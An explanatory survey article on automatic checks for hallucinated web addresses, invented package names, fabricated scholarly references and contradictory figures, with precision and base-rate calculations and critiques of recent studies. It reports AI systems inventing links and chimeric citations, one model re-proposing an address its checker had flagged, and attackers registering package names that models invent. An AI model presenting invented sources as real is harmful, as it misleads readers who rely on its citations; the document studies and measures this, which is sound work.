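# Hallucination tripwires: automatic checks for fabricated links, invented package names and contradictory numbers

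## What these checks are and how their accuracy is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others, and it writes by producing likely continuations. Some of what it writes is false but reads like the true parts, and researchers call such output a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) defines it more broadly, to include text that contradicts itself or that the model's source material does not support.

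A hallucination tripwire is an automatic check that flags one specific type of error in a model's output rather than grading the whole answer. The error might be a web address that never led to a page, a reference to an article nobody wrote, a software package nobody published, or figures that cannot all be true.

### Why a model writes identifiers that point to nothing

Kalai and colleagues relate writing to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this roughly, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The researchers prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors, under conditions that usually hold after the first stage of training, so whatever makes statements hard to sort also leads to false output. Models rarely misspell words because spelling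 follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, it gave three different wrong dates.

The argument about birthdays carries over fairly directly to identifiers. A web address has a regular form (a site name, a folder, a year, a few hyphenated words), and so does a package name. A model learns these forms the way it learns spelling. Knowing which of the countless well-formed strings somebody has registered is much more like knowing a birthday. Unless the training text contained the string often enough, the model has to guess, and its guess will be well formed too.

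*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which presented an earlier version of the theory, found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that tend to appear more than once in training, such as references to books and articles. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Part of the explanation may be that, in the later stage of training, developers tune models to do well on tests. Nine of the ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more on average than leaving the answer blank. They propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing improves the expected score only above 90% confidence.

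### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model about rainfall and about software for cleaning weather data, and receives this answer, made up for illustration:

> The 2024 survey covered 48 weather stations, and 53 of them recorded a drier year than 2023. The full report is at `example.org/rainfall/2024/station-summary`. To clean the station files, install the Python package `raingauge-tidy`.

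A link check requests the web address that a model has given. If the page does not exist, the server usually returns the code 404, "not found". Real pages also disappear, so a 404 does not show that the model invented the link. The check therefore searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed and the link is out of date. If the archive has no copy, the check flags the address as probably fabricated.

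The package check compares a package name with the full list of packages in the registry, the public catalogue from which a package manager installs software (PyPI, for Python). If the name is missing, the check flags it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) counted invented package names the same way in *Package Hallucinations*.

The number check uses only the text itself. It extracts 48 and 53, uses the words "of them" to identify the second figure as a part of the first, and flags a contradiction because a part cannot exceed the whole. It does not show which figure is wrong, and both may be.

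### Lookup checks and consistency checks

The link and package checks are lookup checks, which compare an item in the text with an outside source, such as a web server, archive, registry or publication index. The number check is a consistency check, which compares parts of the text with each other.

Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, illustrate both designs with examples from finance. In the lookup example, a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, but the system retrieves a current figure of 5.00%, so it flags the answer. In the consistency example, the same model is asked in two wordings for one company's profit in the second quarter of 2024 and answers $3.7 billion and then $4.1 billion, a contradiction that reveals a problem without any outside record.

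A lookup check is limited by the completeness of its record. If a genuine page goes offline and no archive has copied it, the check can't distinguish it from an invented one. A consistency check needs no record, but it catches an error only when the error contradicts something else in the text. Pesaranghader and Li warn of a related weakness in methods that measure how much a model's answers vary. A model that is confidently wrong tends to repeat the same wrong answer, which makes the answer look reliable.

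### Why existence is easy to test, and what a pass leaves open

To test an ordinary factual claim, someone has to isolate it, find evidence, and judge whether the evidence supports it, and that last step is subjective. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an automated judge score the factual accuracy of chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and compared its scores with those of three human annotators on 30 samples. The judge came within one point of the humans' median score only 67% of the time.

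Checking whether something exists involves much less judgement. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits 111 million scientific references, chosen because a cited work either exists or does not. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) makes the same point about web addresses, and its link checker is 83 lines of code. The checks are also cheap to run. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, 2026) puts the cost of checking references at about four cents a paper in one scan of a whole conference-scale collection.

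These checks are easy to run, but a pass means little more than what the check tested. Rao and colleagues treat "does the source exist?" as a question that comes before "does the source support the claim?", and the answers can differ widely. They cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Amani and colleagues classed just 1–2% of the web addresses that chatbots cited as hallucinated, but at least 15–20% of the claims in the same kind of answer had no support in any page the system had cited or retrieved. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, makes the same distinction for academic search tools. He says a verified citation proves that the paper exists, but the reader still has to check whether it supports the sentence.

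Spracklen and colleagues point out that a package name can pass because an attacker registered it after models began inventing it. Similarly, the number check would not have flagged the rainfall answer if it had put the drier stations at 43 instead of 53, even if nobody had surveyed any stations.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four quantities describe how well a check works.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.
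- Recall is the share of real errors that raise an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the check wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all checked items that are really wrong.

People easily confuse precision with the false-alarm rate because both involve genuine items that are wrongly flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that a check flags, while precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If nearly all items are genuine, a check can flag only 2% of them and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something.

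Write r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. Of all items checked, a share b is wrong, and the check catches a fraction r of those, which gives correct alarms amounting to r·b. The remaining share, 1−b, is genuine, and the check flags a fraction f of it. Dividing correct alarms by all alarms gives

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

Take a check with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and run it on 100,000 items:

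| Base rate | Items really wrong | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

Every row uses the same check. The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all items are genuine in each case, but the number of errors to catch falls by a factor of 100.

The base rates in the lower rows are realistic. Zhao and colleagues estimate that hallucinated references made up between 0.21% and 1.91% of all references in four large collections of papers by August 2025. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 0.14% in a set of survey papers on language models. At those base rates, the example check would have a precision between 6% and 48%. Fabrication is more common among links that AI systems supply in their own answers, with rates of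 3–13% in the systems Rao and colleagues compared, and the same check would have a precision of roughly 60% to 88% there. Because precision varies this much with the base rate, a precision figure is close to meaningless unless the base rate is given with it.

By the same formula, when errors are rare, a designer can improve precision more by reducing false alarms than by raising recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising recall from 95% to 100% increases precision from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead increases precision to 49%. As a rule of thumb, the false-alarm rate must fall to roughly the base rate before about half the alarms on rare errors are correct.

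Measuring the false-alarm rate in the field is hard because nobody knows in advance which items are genuine. Some references failed to match any index even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and language models are unlikely to have caused those failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier failure rate as their procedure's error floor and count only the excess as hallucination. Their first pass failed to match 4.9% of references. Removing items that were not academic references and then cleaning up badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54%. Since the estimated share of hallucinations stayed below 2% in every collection, most of the first-pass failures must have been genuine. For the same reason, they estimate a rate for the whole population and do not label individual references as fabricated.

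Recall is also hard to measure, because a check leaves no record of the errors it misses. Testers often plant fakes and count how many the check finds, but planted fakes may be easier to catch than real ones. Rao and colleagues cite a reference checker, CiteAudit, whose accuracy was 97% on generated test cases and 90% on real ones.

### The third verdict

Sometimes a check obtains no usable evidence because, for example, a publisher's server refuses automated requests or a registry times out. Consistency checks can also lack the information they need. Profits of $3.7 billion and $4.1 billion contradict each other only if both figures use the same definition of profit, and the text may not specify one. A check that can return only "fine" or "wrong" misclassifies these cases, so it needs a third verdict, "could not tell".

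Rao and colleagues' link checker, urlhealth, labels an address live, dead (missing now, but archived), likely hallucinated (missing and never archived) or unknown. In one set of 29,384 addresses, it labelled 5,898 unknown, about 20%. More than half of these had returned the code 403 (the server refused access), and another quarter had returned 429 (too many requests). The researchers then opened a sample of 600 unknown addresses in a real, automated browser. They found that 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or a page that blocks bots on a site that was clearly operating, and 11% were dead.

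A less careful check that counted every unknown as a fabrication would have wrongly flagged about 5,250 live or blocked pages, scaling up from the sample, or about 18 in every 100 addresses checked. Adding those 18 points to the 2% false-alarm rate in the worked example cuts precision from 84% to 35% at a base rate of 10%, from 32% to under 5% at 1%, and from 4.5% to about 0.5% at 0.1%. Any plausible weakness in recall would cause a far smaller loss. İlter's audit never counts a failed lookup as non-existence, and under that rule none of the 939 references that an earlier version had labelled phantoms turned out to be fabricated. Amani and colleagues likewise exclude timeouts, robot barriers and temporary server faults from their hallucination counts.

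Some real errors end up under the third verdict, "could not tell". Among the sampled addresses in this group, nearly half of those that had failed with a connection error were dead, against 0.3% of those that had returned a 403. A check that returned "could not tell" for everything except the most blatant fakes would have excellent precision but be almost useless, so the share of undecided items belongs next to the precision figure. For urlhealth that share was 10–20%, depending on the model that supplied the links, and Rao and colleagues regard it as a practical ceiling on what automatic link checking can settle.

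## Fabricated web addresses

The link check in the rainfall example has only a few steps, but each involves a choice that can make a real page look invented or let an invented one through. Rao and colleagues released a checker, urlhealth, that is a useful example because they also tested where it goes wrong.

### The check, step by step

The program must first extract the addresses from the text. Rao and colleagues searched one set of stored answers for any string beginning with "http" or "https". This kind of search can include a bracket or full stop that follows the address, which makes a correctly written address fail. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a parser that reads the answer's formatting. The parser removes code blocks, recognises footnotes, numbered references and inline links, merges duplicates, and pairs each address with the sentences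 that cite it.

The program then sends a HEAD request, which asks a server for the status of a page without its contents. Some servers reject HEAD requests for pages that open normally in a browser. According to PyPI's *urlhealth* page, the program therefore tries again with GET, which fetches the whole page, if the server returns 405 (request type not allowed), 501 (request type not supported) or 403 (access refused).

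The server's answer includes a three-digit status code, which urlhealth converts into one of four verdicts:

| Response | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The server reports success | Live |
| 404 | The server finds no page at this address | Dead if the Wayback Machine has a copy, otherwise likely hallucinated |
| 403 | The server refuses access | Unknown |
| 429 | The visitor has sent too many requests | Unknown |
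| 500 and above | The server has a fault, often a temporary one | Unknown |
| Connection error | No server answered, or not in time | Unknown |

urlhealth queries the Wayback Machine only after a 404. PyPI lists two outcomes, copy found and no copy found. Anyone adapting the check should add a third for when the archive fails to respond, since counting an outage as "no copy" would wrongly flag a burst of addresses as fabricated. Amani and colleagues also query the archive after a 410, the code for a page that its owner has permanently removed. That choice is debatable because a 410 normally means that the page existed, yet their check labels the address hallucinated if the archive never copied it.

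Connection errors are the hardest outcome to interpret. A request fails if the model invented the site name, but it also fails if a real site is temporarily offline or drops automated requests without replying. urlhealth returns "unknown" in both cases, so it never labels an address on an invented site as hallucinated. A separate query to the domain name system, the directory that translates site names into machine addresses, would resolve many of these cases because it can show that a name does not exist.

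An invented address can also appear live, for two common reasons. Many servers redirect visitors when a page has moved, but some redirect every unknown address to their home page, so a program that follows redirects receives a 200. Other servers display a "page not found" message but still return a 200, which web engineers call a soft 404. A status code alone can't reveal either problem. One remedy is a control request, in which the program requests a second address made of random letters from the same site and compares the two responses. If the random address also returns a 200 and a similar page, the first 200 is not evidence that the original address is real. The same test can identify a site that returns 403 for every address. It does not help if an attacker has registered a domain that models invent and put a page at the expected address.

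### Ten systems from 2024 and 2025

Rao and colleagues based their main measurements on DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English for which other researchers had already collected answers from 23 AI systems. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two are deep research agents, which search, read and search again before writing a long report. The other eight are search-augmented models, which answer after a single query with web search. The systems they left out included three whose addresses were all classified as hallucinated, which they took as a sign that these systems had not really searched the web.

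The survey used a broader rule than urlhealth does. It counted an address as non-resolving if the address returned any error code except 403, or if the connection failed or timed out. Rao and colleagues then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine. They counted it as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
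|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
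| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Depending on the system, 3–13% of addresses were hallucinated and 5–18% did not resolve. The rows add up to 23,269 addresses; the 53,090 in the paper's abstract appears to cover the whole dataset. Some of the samples are small. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's hallucination rate is 3.0% to 7.7%, which includes the rates of most other search-augmented models.

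Rao and colleagues pooled the addresses by type of system and found that the deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of theirs and the search-augmented models 4.8%. The non-resolving rates were 16.2% and 6.8%. They suggest that an agent working through many steps may blend patterns from the pages it has read into plausible addresses that do not exist. That may be right about Gemini's agent, but it does not fit OpenAI's, whose rate of 3.5% is below the pooled rate for search-augmented models. Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the addresses in the deep research pool, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that one product. Giving every system equal weight narrows the gap to 8.4% against 5.7%. The pool contains only two agents, so I would not call the remaining gap evidence about deep research in general.

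The split between hallucinated and stale links is more informative than the totals, because the two faults have different remedies. About 65% of the non-resolving links from OpenAI's agent were stale, as one would expect from a system that searches the web using a partly outdated index. A fresher index would fix most of those. By contrast, none of the roughly 110 non-resolving links from the four GPT models had a copy in the archive. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models write addresses without drawing on the search results, though they could not inspect the systems to confirm it. The complete absence of stale links is odd and worth checking. If the models added something to their addresses that the archived versions lack, such as a tracking tag, the lookup would fail for real pages too, and stale links would be counted as hallucinated.

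The other dataset, ExpertQA, consists of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 supplied 168,021 addresses in response, of which 8.2% did not resolve. Gemini had the lowest rate (4.2%), followed by GPT-5.1 (8.5%) and Claude (9.4%). Longer source lists were not more reliable, as GPT-5.1 supplied 46 addresses per question and Gemini 11. Overall rates also differed by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare, where Gemini's was 5.3%.

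The ExpertQA figures reflect the upkeep of search indexes more than hallucination. Rao and colleagues took those addresses from the search data that each provider's interface returns with an answer, and a dead address in that data most likely comes from an outdated index entry. The 3–13% range rests on the ten DRBench systems, whose addresses came from the text that the models wrote.

### Newer systems

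Newer models have since replaced all of these, and later measurements find fewer broken links. In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions, requiring them to cite sources and do a minimum amount of searching. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 94% and 100% of links worked. GPT-5.4 failed one of 2,159 link tests. Two of the three open models did much worse, with 81% for Llama 4 Maverick and 84% for OSS-120B. The test counted refusals and timeouts as failures and did not check failed links against a web archive. Fabricated links must therefore be some fraction of the 0–6% that failed for the commercial models, plus any soft 404s that were counted as working.

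In a study published in September 2026, Amani and colleagues distinguished fabricated links from stale ones. They analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and judged that ChatGPT had fabricated 1.9% of the addresses it cited, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek, 1.2% for Claude and 0.3% for Grok. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts directly to more recent models. GPT-5.3 produced one fabricated link in 534 and Grok 4.3 produced six in 4,406, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 121 in 6,790, or 1.8%.

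Some of the drop from 3–13% to under 2% is probably real progress, but the two studies count differently. Amani and colleagues query the archive only after a 404 or 410 and leave every other failure undecided, which excludes 7–12% of links. The DRBench survey checked the archive after nearly every kind of failure, so it had more chances to find an address missing there. The users' questions were also everyday ones, which take far fewer links to answer than a research report does. Nobody has run both rules on the same set of addresses, so the share of the drop that comes from better models is unknown.

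### What a 403 means for precision

In the browser audit by Rao and colleagues, 89% of the sampled "unknown" addresses were not dead. The share was 99.7% for addresses that had originally returned a 403 and 99.1% for those with a 429, but only 52% for connection errors and 24% for the remaining codes. The 403s came mostly from academic sites that block automated visitors, such as ScienceDirect, MDPI, ResearchGate and Oxford University Press.

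A link that is "not dead" may still be fabricated. Of the 383 sampled addresses that had returned a 403, only 16% displayed a page in the browser. The other 84% led to a paywall or a barrier against bots, which shows that the site is running but not whether it has that particular page. A publisher that blocks all bots may return the same 403 for an article that does not exist. The audit therefore shows that a 403 is not evidence of fabrication, which is enough for urlhealth's purposes, but it does not show that 99.7% of these links are genuine.

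Treating a 403 as a fabrication would still greatly reduce the check's precision. In ExpertQA, 403s made up 6.6% of the addresses from Gemini and 17.0% of those from Claude. At these rates, if a check of 1,000 links found every fabricated one and raised no other false alarms, and if all the pages that returned a 403 were real, counting 403s as fabrications would add between 66 and 170 false alarms. The table shows the resulting precision at three base rates: that of Gemini's deep research agent, that of the search-augmented models in DRBench, and one in the range that Amani and colleagues report.

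| Fabricated links per 1,000 | Precision, 403s left undecided | Precision, 66 refusals flagged | Precision, 170 refusals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 100% | 67% | 44% |
| 48 | 100% | 42% | 22% |
| 15 | 100% | 19% | 8% |

If invented addresses were as common behind the barriers as elsewhere, the 22% in the middle row would rise only to 26%. False alarms would also be more common in some subjects than others, since 403s made up 21–25% of the links on architecture and 3–9% of those on law. The wrongly flagged pages would mostly be journal articles, which are often the better sources in an answer.

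### Whether the reported rates are lower bounds

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, and Amani and colleagues say the same of theirs. This is true only if the errors that hide fabricated links outnumber the errors that make real pages look fabricated.

The survey never counts a 403 as hallucinated, so it misses invented addresses on sites that block bots. This lowers the measured rate modestly. If invented addresses were as common among the refused links as among the others, a model with 17% of its links refused and a measured rate of 4.8% would have a true rate of 5.8%. Soft 404s and blanket redirects also lower the measured rate, but neither study estimates by how much.

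Gaps in the archive inflate the count of hallucinated links, because they make real pages look invented. Rao and colleagues reverse this in one passage, writing that incomplete coverage can make hallucinated links look stale. In a footnote they correctly describe the effect as over-counting, but list it among the reasons why their rates are too low. They also name archived error pages there as the only plausible source of over-counting, although an archived error page would make an invented address look stale and so reduce the count. Their remaining argument is that 89% of "unknown" links turned out to be live or blocked. urlhealth leaves those links undecided, but the survey set aside only the 403s. A working page that returned a 429 or a temporary server error counted as non-resolving, and as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. The exception was Reddit links, which Rao and colleagues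 treated as live after spot checks.

Amani and colleagues recorded whether each cited address had appeared in the search results, which allows a rough test of how much these errors matter. A model that copies an address from its search results has not invented it, so if the label "hallucinated" measured invention, such links should almost never receive that label.

| Platform | Cited links found in search results | Of these, labelled hallucinated | Other cited links | Of these, labelled hallucinated |
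|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 159,580 | 3,190 (2.0%) | 8,930 | 87 (1.0%) |
| Claude | 5,409 | 60 (1.1%) | 259 | 8 (3.1%) |
| Grok | 1,943 | 5 (0.3%) | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 132 (1.7%) | 0 | – |

On ChatGPT the label was twice as common among links from the search results as among the rest. If every address that the search tool returned had once led to a page, at most 87 of the 3,277 labels could be correct, a precision below 3%. The search tool may have returned some addresses that never worked, perhaps because its index stored them wrongly, but that would be an index error, not a hallucination by the model. Age is probably part of the explanation too, because some of the donated conversations were years old and pages had time to disappear. Age can't explain everything, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.8% on fresh answers in which every cited link came from search.

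Links from search results could provide a baseline error rate here, as references from before ChatGPT did for Zhao and colleagues. Subtracting that baseline leaves no excess errors for ChatGPT and an excess of about two percentage points for Claude, though the Claude figure is based on eight links.

A floor of two points would account for most of the 3.0% that Rao and colleagues measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but little of the 13.3% for Gemini's agent. Their floor may be higher, because their rule checks more kinds of failure against the archive, which covers the web unevenly, and DRBench includes non-English questions by design. Gemini's agent still very likely invented many addresses, but the lowest rates could consist largely of real pages that nobody archived, so "lower bound" is the wrong description for them.

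### Letting a model check its own links

A check can also run while the model is still writing, so that the model can replace a bad link before anyone sees it. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 the urlhealth tool and asked each 435 ExpertQA questions. Claude and GPT-5.1 could search the web and test addresses in the same turn, with no limit on the number of rounds. Google's interface did not allow the two tools together, so Gemini wrote an answer first and checked its links afterwards. Claude typically took four rounds because it cited the most sources, and the other two typically took two.

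According to the paper's text, the share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The accompanying table does not match these figures. For GPT-5.1, it lists 0.6% of links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, for a total of 2.4%.

Different denominators could explain this. The table's caption gives its percentages as shares of all the links a model proposed, while the text refers to links in final answers. GPT-5.1 proposed 4,829 links, of which about 116 were dead or likely hallucinated. If it dropped most of those after checking, a rate of 0.6% in the final answers is plausible. The explanation also works for Gemini, whose rate is 0.7% among proposed links and 0.1% among final ones. It doesn't work for Claude, whose rate is higher in the final answers (0.8%) than among the proposed links (0.5%).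 About 40 of Claude's 7,985 proposed links were bad. For those to make up 0.8% of the final set, Claude would have had to keep all of them and discard roughly 3,000 other links, or about 1,600 on the most generous rounding. A model with a working link checker is unlikely to do that. Rao and colleagues do not give the number of links in the final answers, and elsewhere in the text they describe the table's percentages as results for final answers, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

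Even on the more pessimistic reading, GPT-5.1 went from 16.0% to 2.4%, a sevenfold reduction rather than the 26-fold one the paper reports. The starting rate is a little puzzling, because GPT-5.1 had a non-resolving rate of 8.5% on the full set of questions, under a rule that counts more kinds of failure. All of these percentages leave out unknown links, but the share of unknown links was no higher after correction than the baseline's roughly 20%, so there is no sign that the models improved their scores by switching to sites that block robots. All three results are limited because urlhealth was both the models' tool and the measure of their success, so any soft 404 it missed would have counted as a success.

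Access to urlhealth was not enough. In a preliminary experiment with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were not live. The model called urlhealth as instructed, was told that an address was likely hallucinated, and then proposed the same address. Forty-eight hallucinated addresses remained for this reason, some after as many as 14 rounds of correction. When Rao and colleagues replaced GPT-5 nano with GPT-5.1, the rate fell to 0.6%.

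### Live pages that do not support the claim

urlhealth does not read the page a link leads to. If the address in the rainfall answer had led to a page of bus timetables, the server would have returned a 200 status code and urlhealth would have labelled the link live.

Onweller and colleagues measured how often working links lead to irrelevant pages. After testing whether a link worked, they asked a language model to judge whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supported the facts in that sentence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94% of links worked but only 81% led to a relevant page. Across the 11 commercial models, the gap between working and relevant links was 3 to 13 percentage points, mostly because of live pages about something else. They gave the judging model at most 5,000 characters of each page to assess relevance, so it may have missed relevant passages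 further down.

Pages on the right topic that do not support the sentence citing them are much more common. Among the commercial models, the share of citations that passed the factual support test ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The test was strict, since the judge failed a citation if the page left the matter uncertain. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Even so, the contrast with the link test is very large. GPT-5.4 had the best links, but only 48% of its citations had factual support.

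More searching widened the gap between working links and factual support. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of tool calls that GPT-5.4 could make from 2 to 150, its factual support fell from 79% to 17%, while the share of working links never dropped below 97%. For Claude Opus 4.6, factual support fell from 80% to 58%, and all its links worked at 150 calls.

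## Fabricated scholarly references

A scholarly reference has more parts to check than a web address: authors, a title, a journal or conference, a year and often an identifier. A model can get one part right and invent the rest. Checkers differ in which parts they compare and in how they classify a reference when a comparison fails. These differences are a large part of why estimates of fabrication in published papers range from about one reference in 3,000 to one in six.

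### Matching a reference to a real work

A checker first splits the reference into fields. Mistakes at this stage cause many of the later false alarms. Many checkers use GROBID, an open-source program that reads references from PDF files. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found that GROBID often lost the entries after a page break, so a paper with 50 references might yield only about 10. They first ran another program to locate the blocks of text that held the references.

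If the reference includes a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or an arXiv number (the equivalent for preprints on arXiv), the checker looks up that identifier. It should then compare the record it finds with the reference, since the identifier may belong to a different work. If there is no identifier, or the lookup fails, the checker searches for the title in indexes such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and DBLP, and scores how closely each result matches.

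The next step, which many checkers skip, is to compare the author lists. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) compared surnames exactly and then approximately, used first names or initials to confirm matches, and had a special rule for lists that end in "et al."

Checkers use slower methods for references that still have no match. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called CiteVerifier that tries a general web search, then has a language model parse the reference again in case a garbled title caused the failure. *RefChecker* (Russinovich) describes a tool that queries five indexes, then has a language model search the web. If the model finds a more likely source than the first index match, the tool compares the reference with that source before deciding.

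Zhao and colleagues search Google Scholar last. They accept a reference if several papers have cited a work with the same title, even if they cannot find the work. This rule keeps genuine but obscure works from being rejected, but it also accepts an invented title once enough authors have copied it. Google Scholar holds a growing number of entries that Zhao and colleagues could not link to any real publication and that exist only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues investigated one of these, an article on hardware security supposedly published in 2018. The journal's archive did not contain it, and the volume and page numbers did not fit that year's issues.

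### Scoring how similar two titles are

Most checkers score titles with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a score from 0 to 100:

sim = 100·(1 − distance / longer length)

Suppose a real article is titled "Rainfall and drought in northern Spain", and a model cites "Rainfall and drought in southern Spain", which nobody wrote. Changing "northern" to "southern" takes two character substitutions, and each title has 38 characters including spaces, so the score is 100·(1 − 2/38) = 94.7.

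Suppose the real title continues with ": evidence from 48 weather stations", and a human author cites the article without its subtitle. The full title has 73 characters and the distance is 35, so this genuine reference scores 100·(1 − 35/73) = 52.1, compared with 95 for the fabricated one.

Denny and colleagues avoid the subtitle problem by comparing each reference separately with the full title, the main title and the subtitle. The other problem has no similar fix, because a score of 95 can mean either a typing error or a different article.

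Xu and colleagues set the pass mark at 90, as do Sakai and colleagues. When Xu and colleagues checked model-written references by hand, all 400 that had passed were genuine and 392 of the 400 that had failed were fabricated. In support of the threshold, they also report that only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 90 or less, compared with 50.3% of those that language models wrote on request. The 50.3% isn't evidence that the threshold catches fakes, because they used the same threshold to decide which of the models' references were fake.

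### Why chimeric references pass

A chimeric reference joins parts of a real work to invented authors, an invented title or a false venue. Denny and colleagues found one in a computing-education paper. The reference gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a 2023 article but credited the article to three well-known researchers who had not written it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives other examples from 100 fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, found the 100 references by scanning 4,841 accepted papers. The table shows how three chimeric references fare on each comparison.

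| Reference | Identifier leads to a real work | Title matches | Authors match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", credited to Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", credited to Wang and others | Yes | No | No |
| "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", credited to Paolone and others | None given | No | Yes |

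A checker that only tests whether identifiers work would accept the first two, and one that only compares titles would accept the first. The third fails on its title, but a reviewer who searched for the authors would find that they did publish a paper together in 2020.

Of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 13 were entirely invented and 17 were chimeric, combining a real title with at least some invented authors. A title check alone would have missed those 17, more than half of the total. Seven of the 17 also named at least one correct author, so a check that also required one matching surname would still have missed them.

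Ansari classified 66 of the 100 NeurIPS references as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four mainly misused a real identifier, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that matched nothing. Another 29 misused a real identifier as a secondary feature, so about a third of the references may have carried a working identifier. These shares are rough because Ansari classified the references alone and the classes overlap.

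Comparing authors catches many chimeric references, but it brings false alarms of its own. Denny and colleagues worked with records from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society and publisher. Their program matched 39,620 references to ACM publications and flagged 1,278 because the authors differed. In 450 of these the program had matched the reference to the wrong work. The team sorted the other 828 by hand:

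- In 229, the reference was correct in the published PDF but damaged in ACM's database. One record had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".
- In 225, the author list contained a real error, usually a missing name.
- Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 cited committee reports, which people credit in many different ways.
- The remaining 36 were typing errors or unusual ways of writing "et al."

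### An audit that its author overturned

İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, the re-audit mentioned earlier, cleared all 939 references that the paper it replaced had flagged as "phantoms", so the original detector had a precision of zero. The earlier paper, *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), was submitted on 24 January 2026 and reported that 17.0% of the 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on language models were phantoms. It defined a phantom as a reference that led to no digital object "despite aggressive forensic recovery".

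The first version looked up any DOI or arXiv number and accepted the reference if the server reported success. Otherwise it searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar by title. It counted a score of 85 or more as valid, a score from 50 to 85 as "sloppy" but real, and anything lower as a phantom. Its method description and tables reveal four errors.

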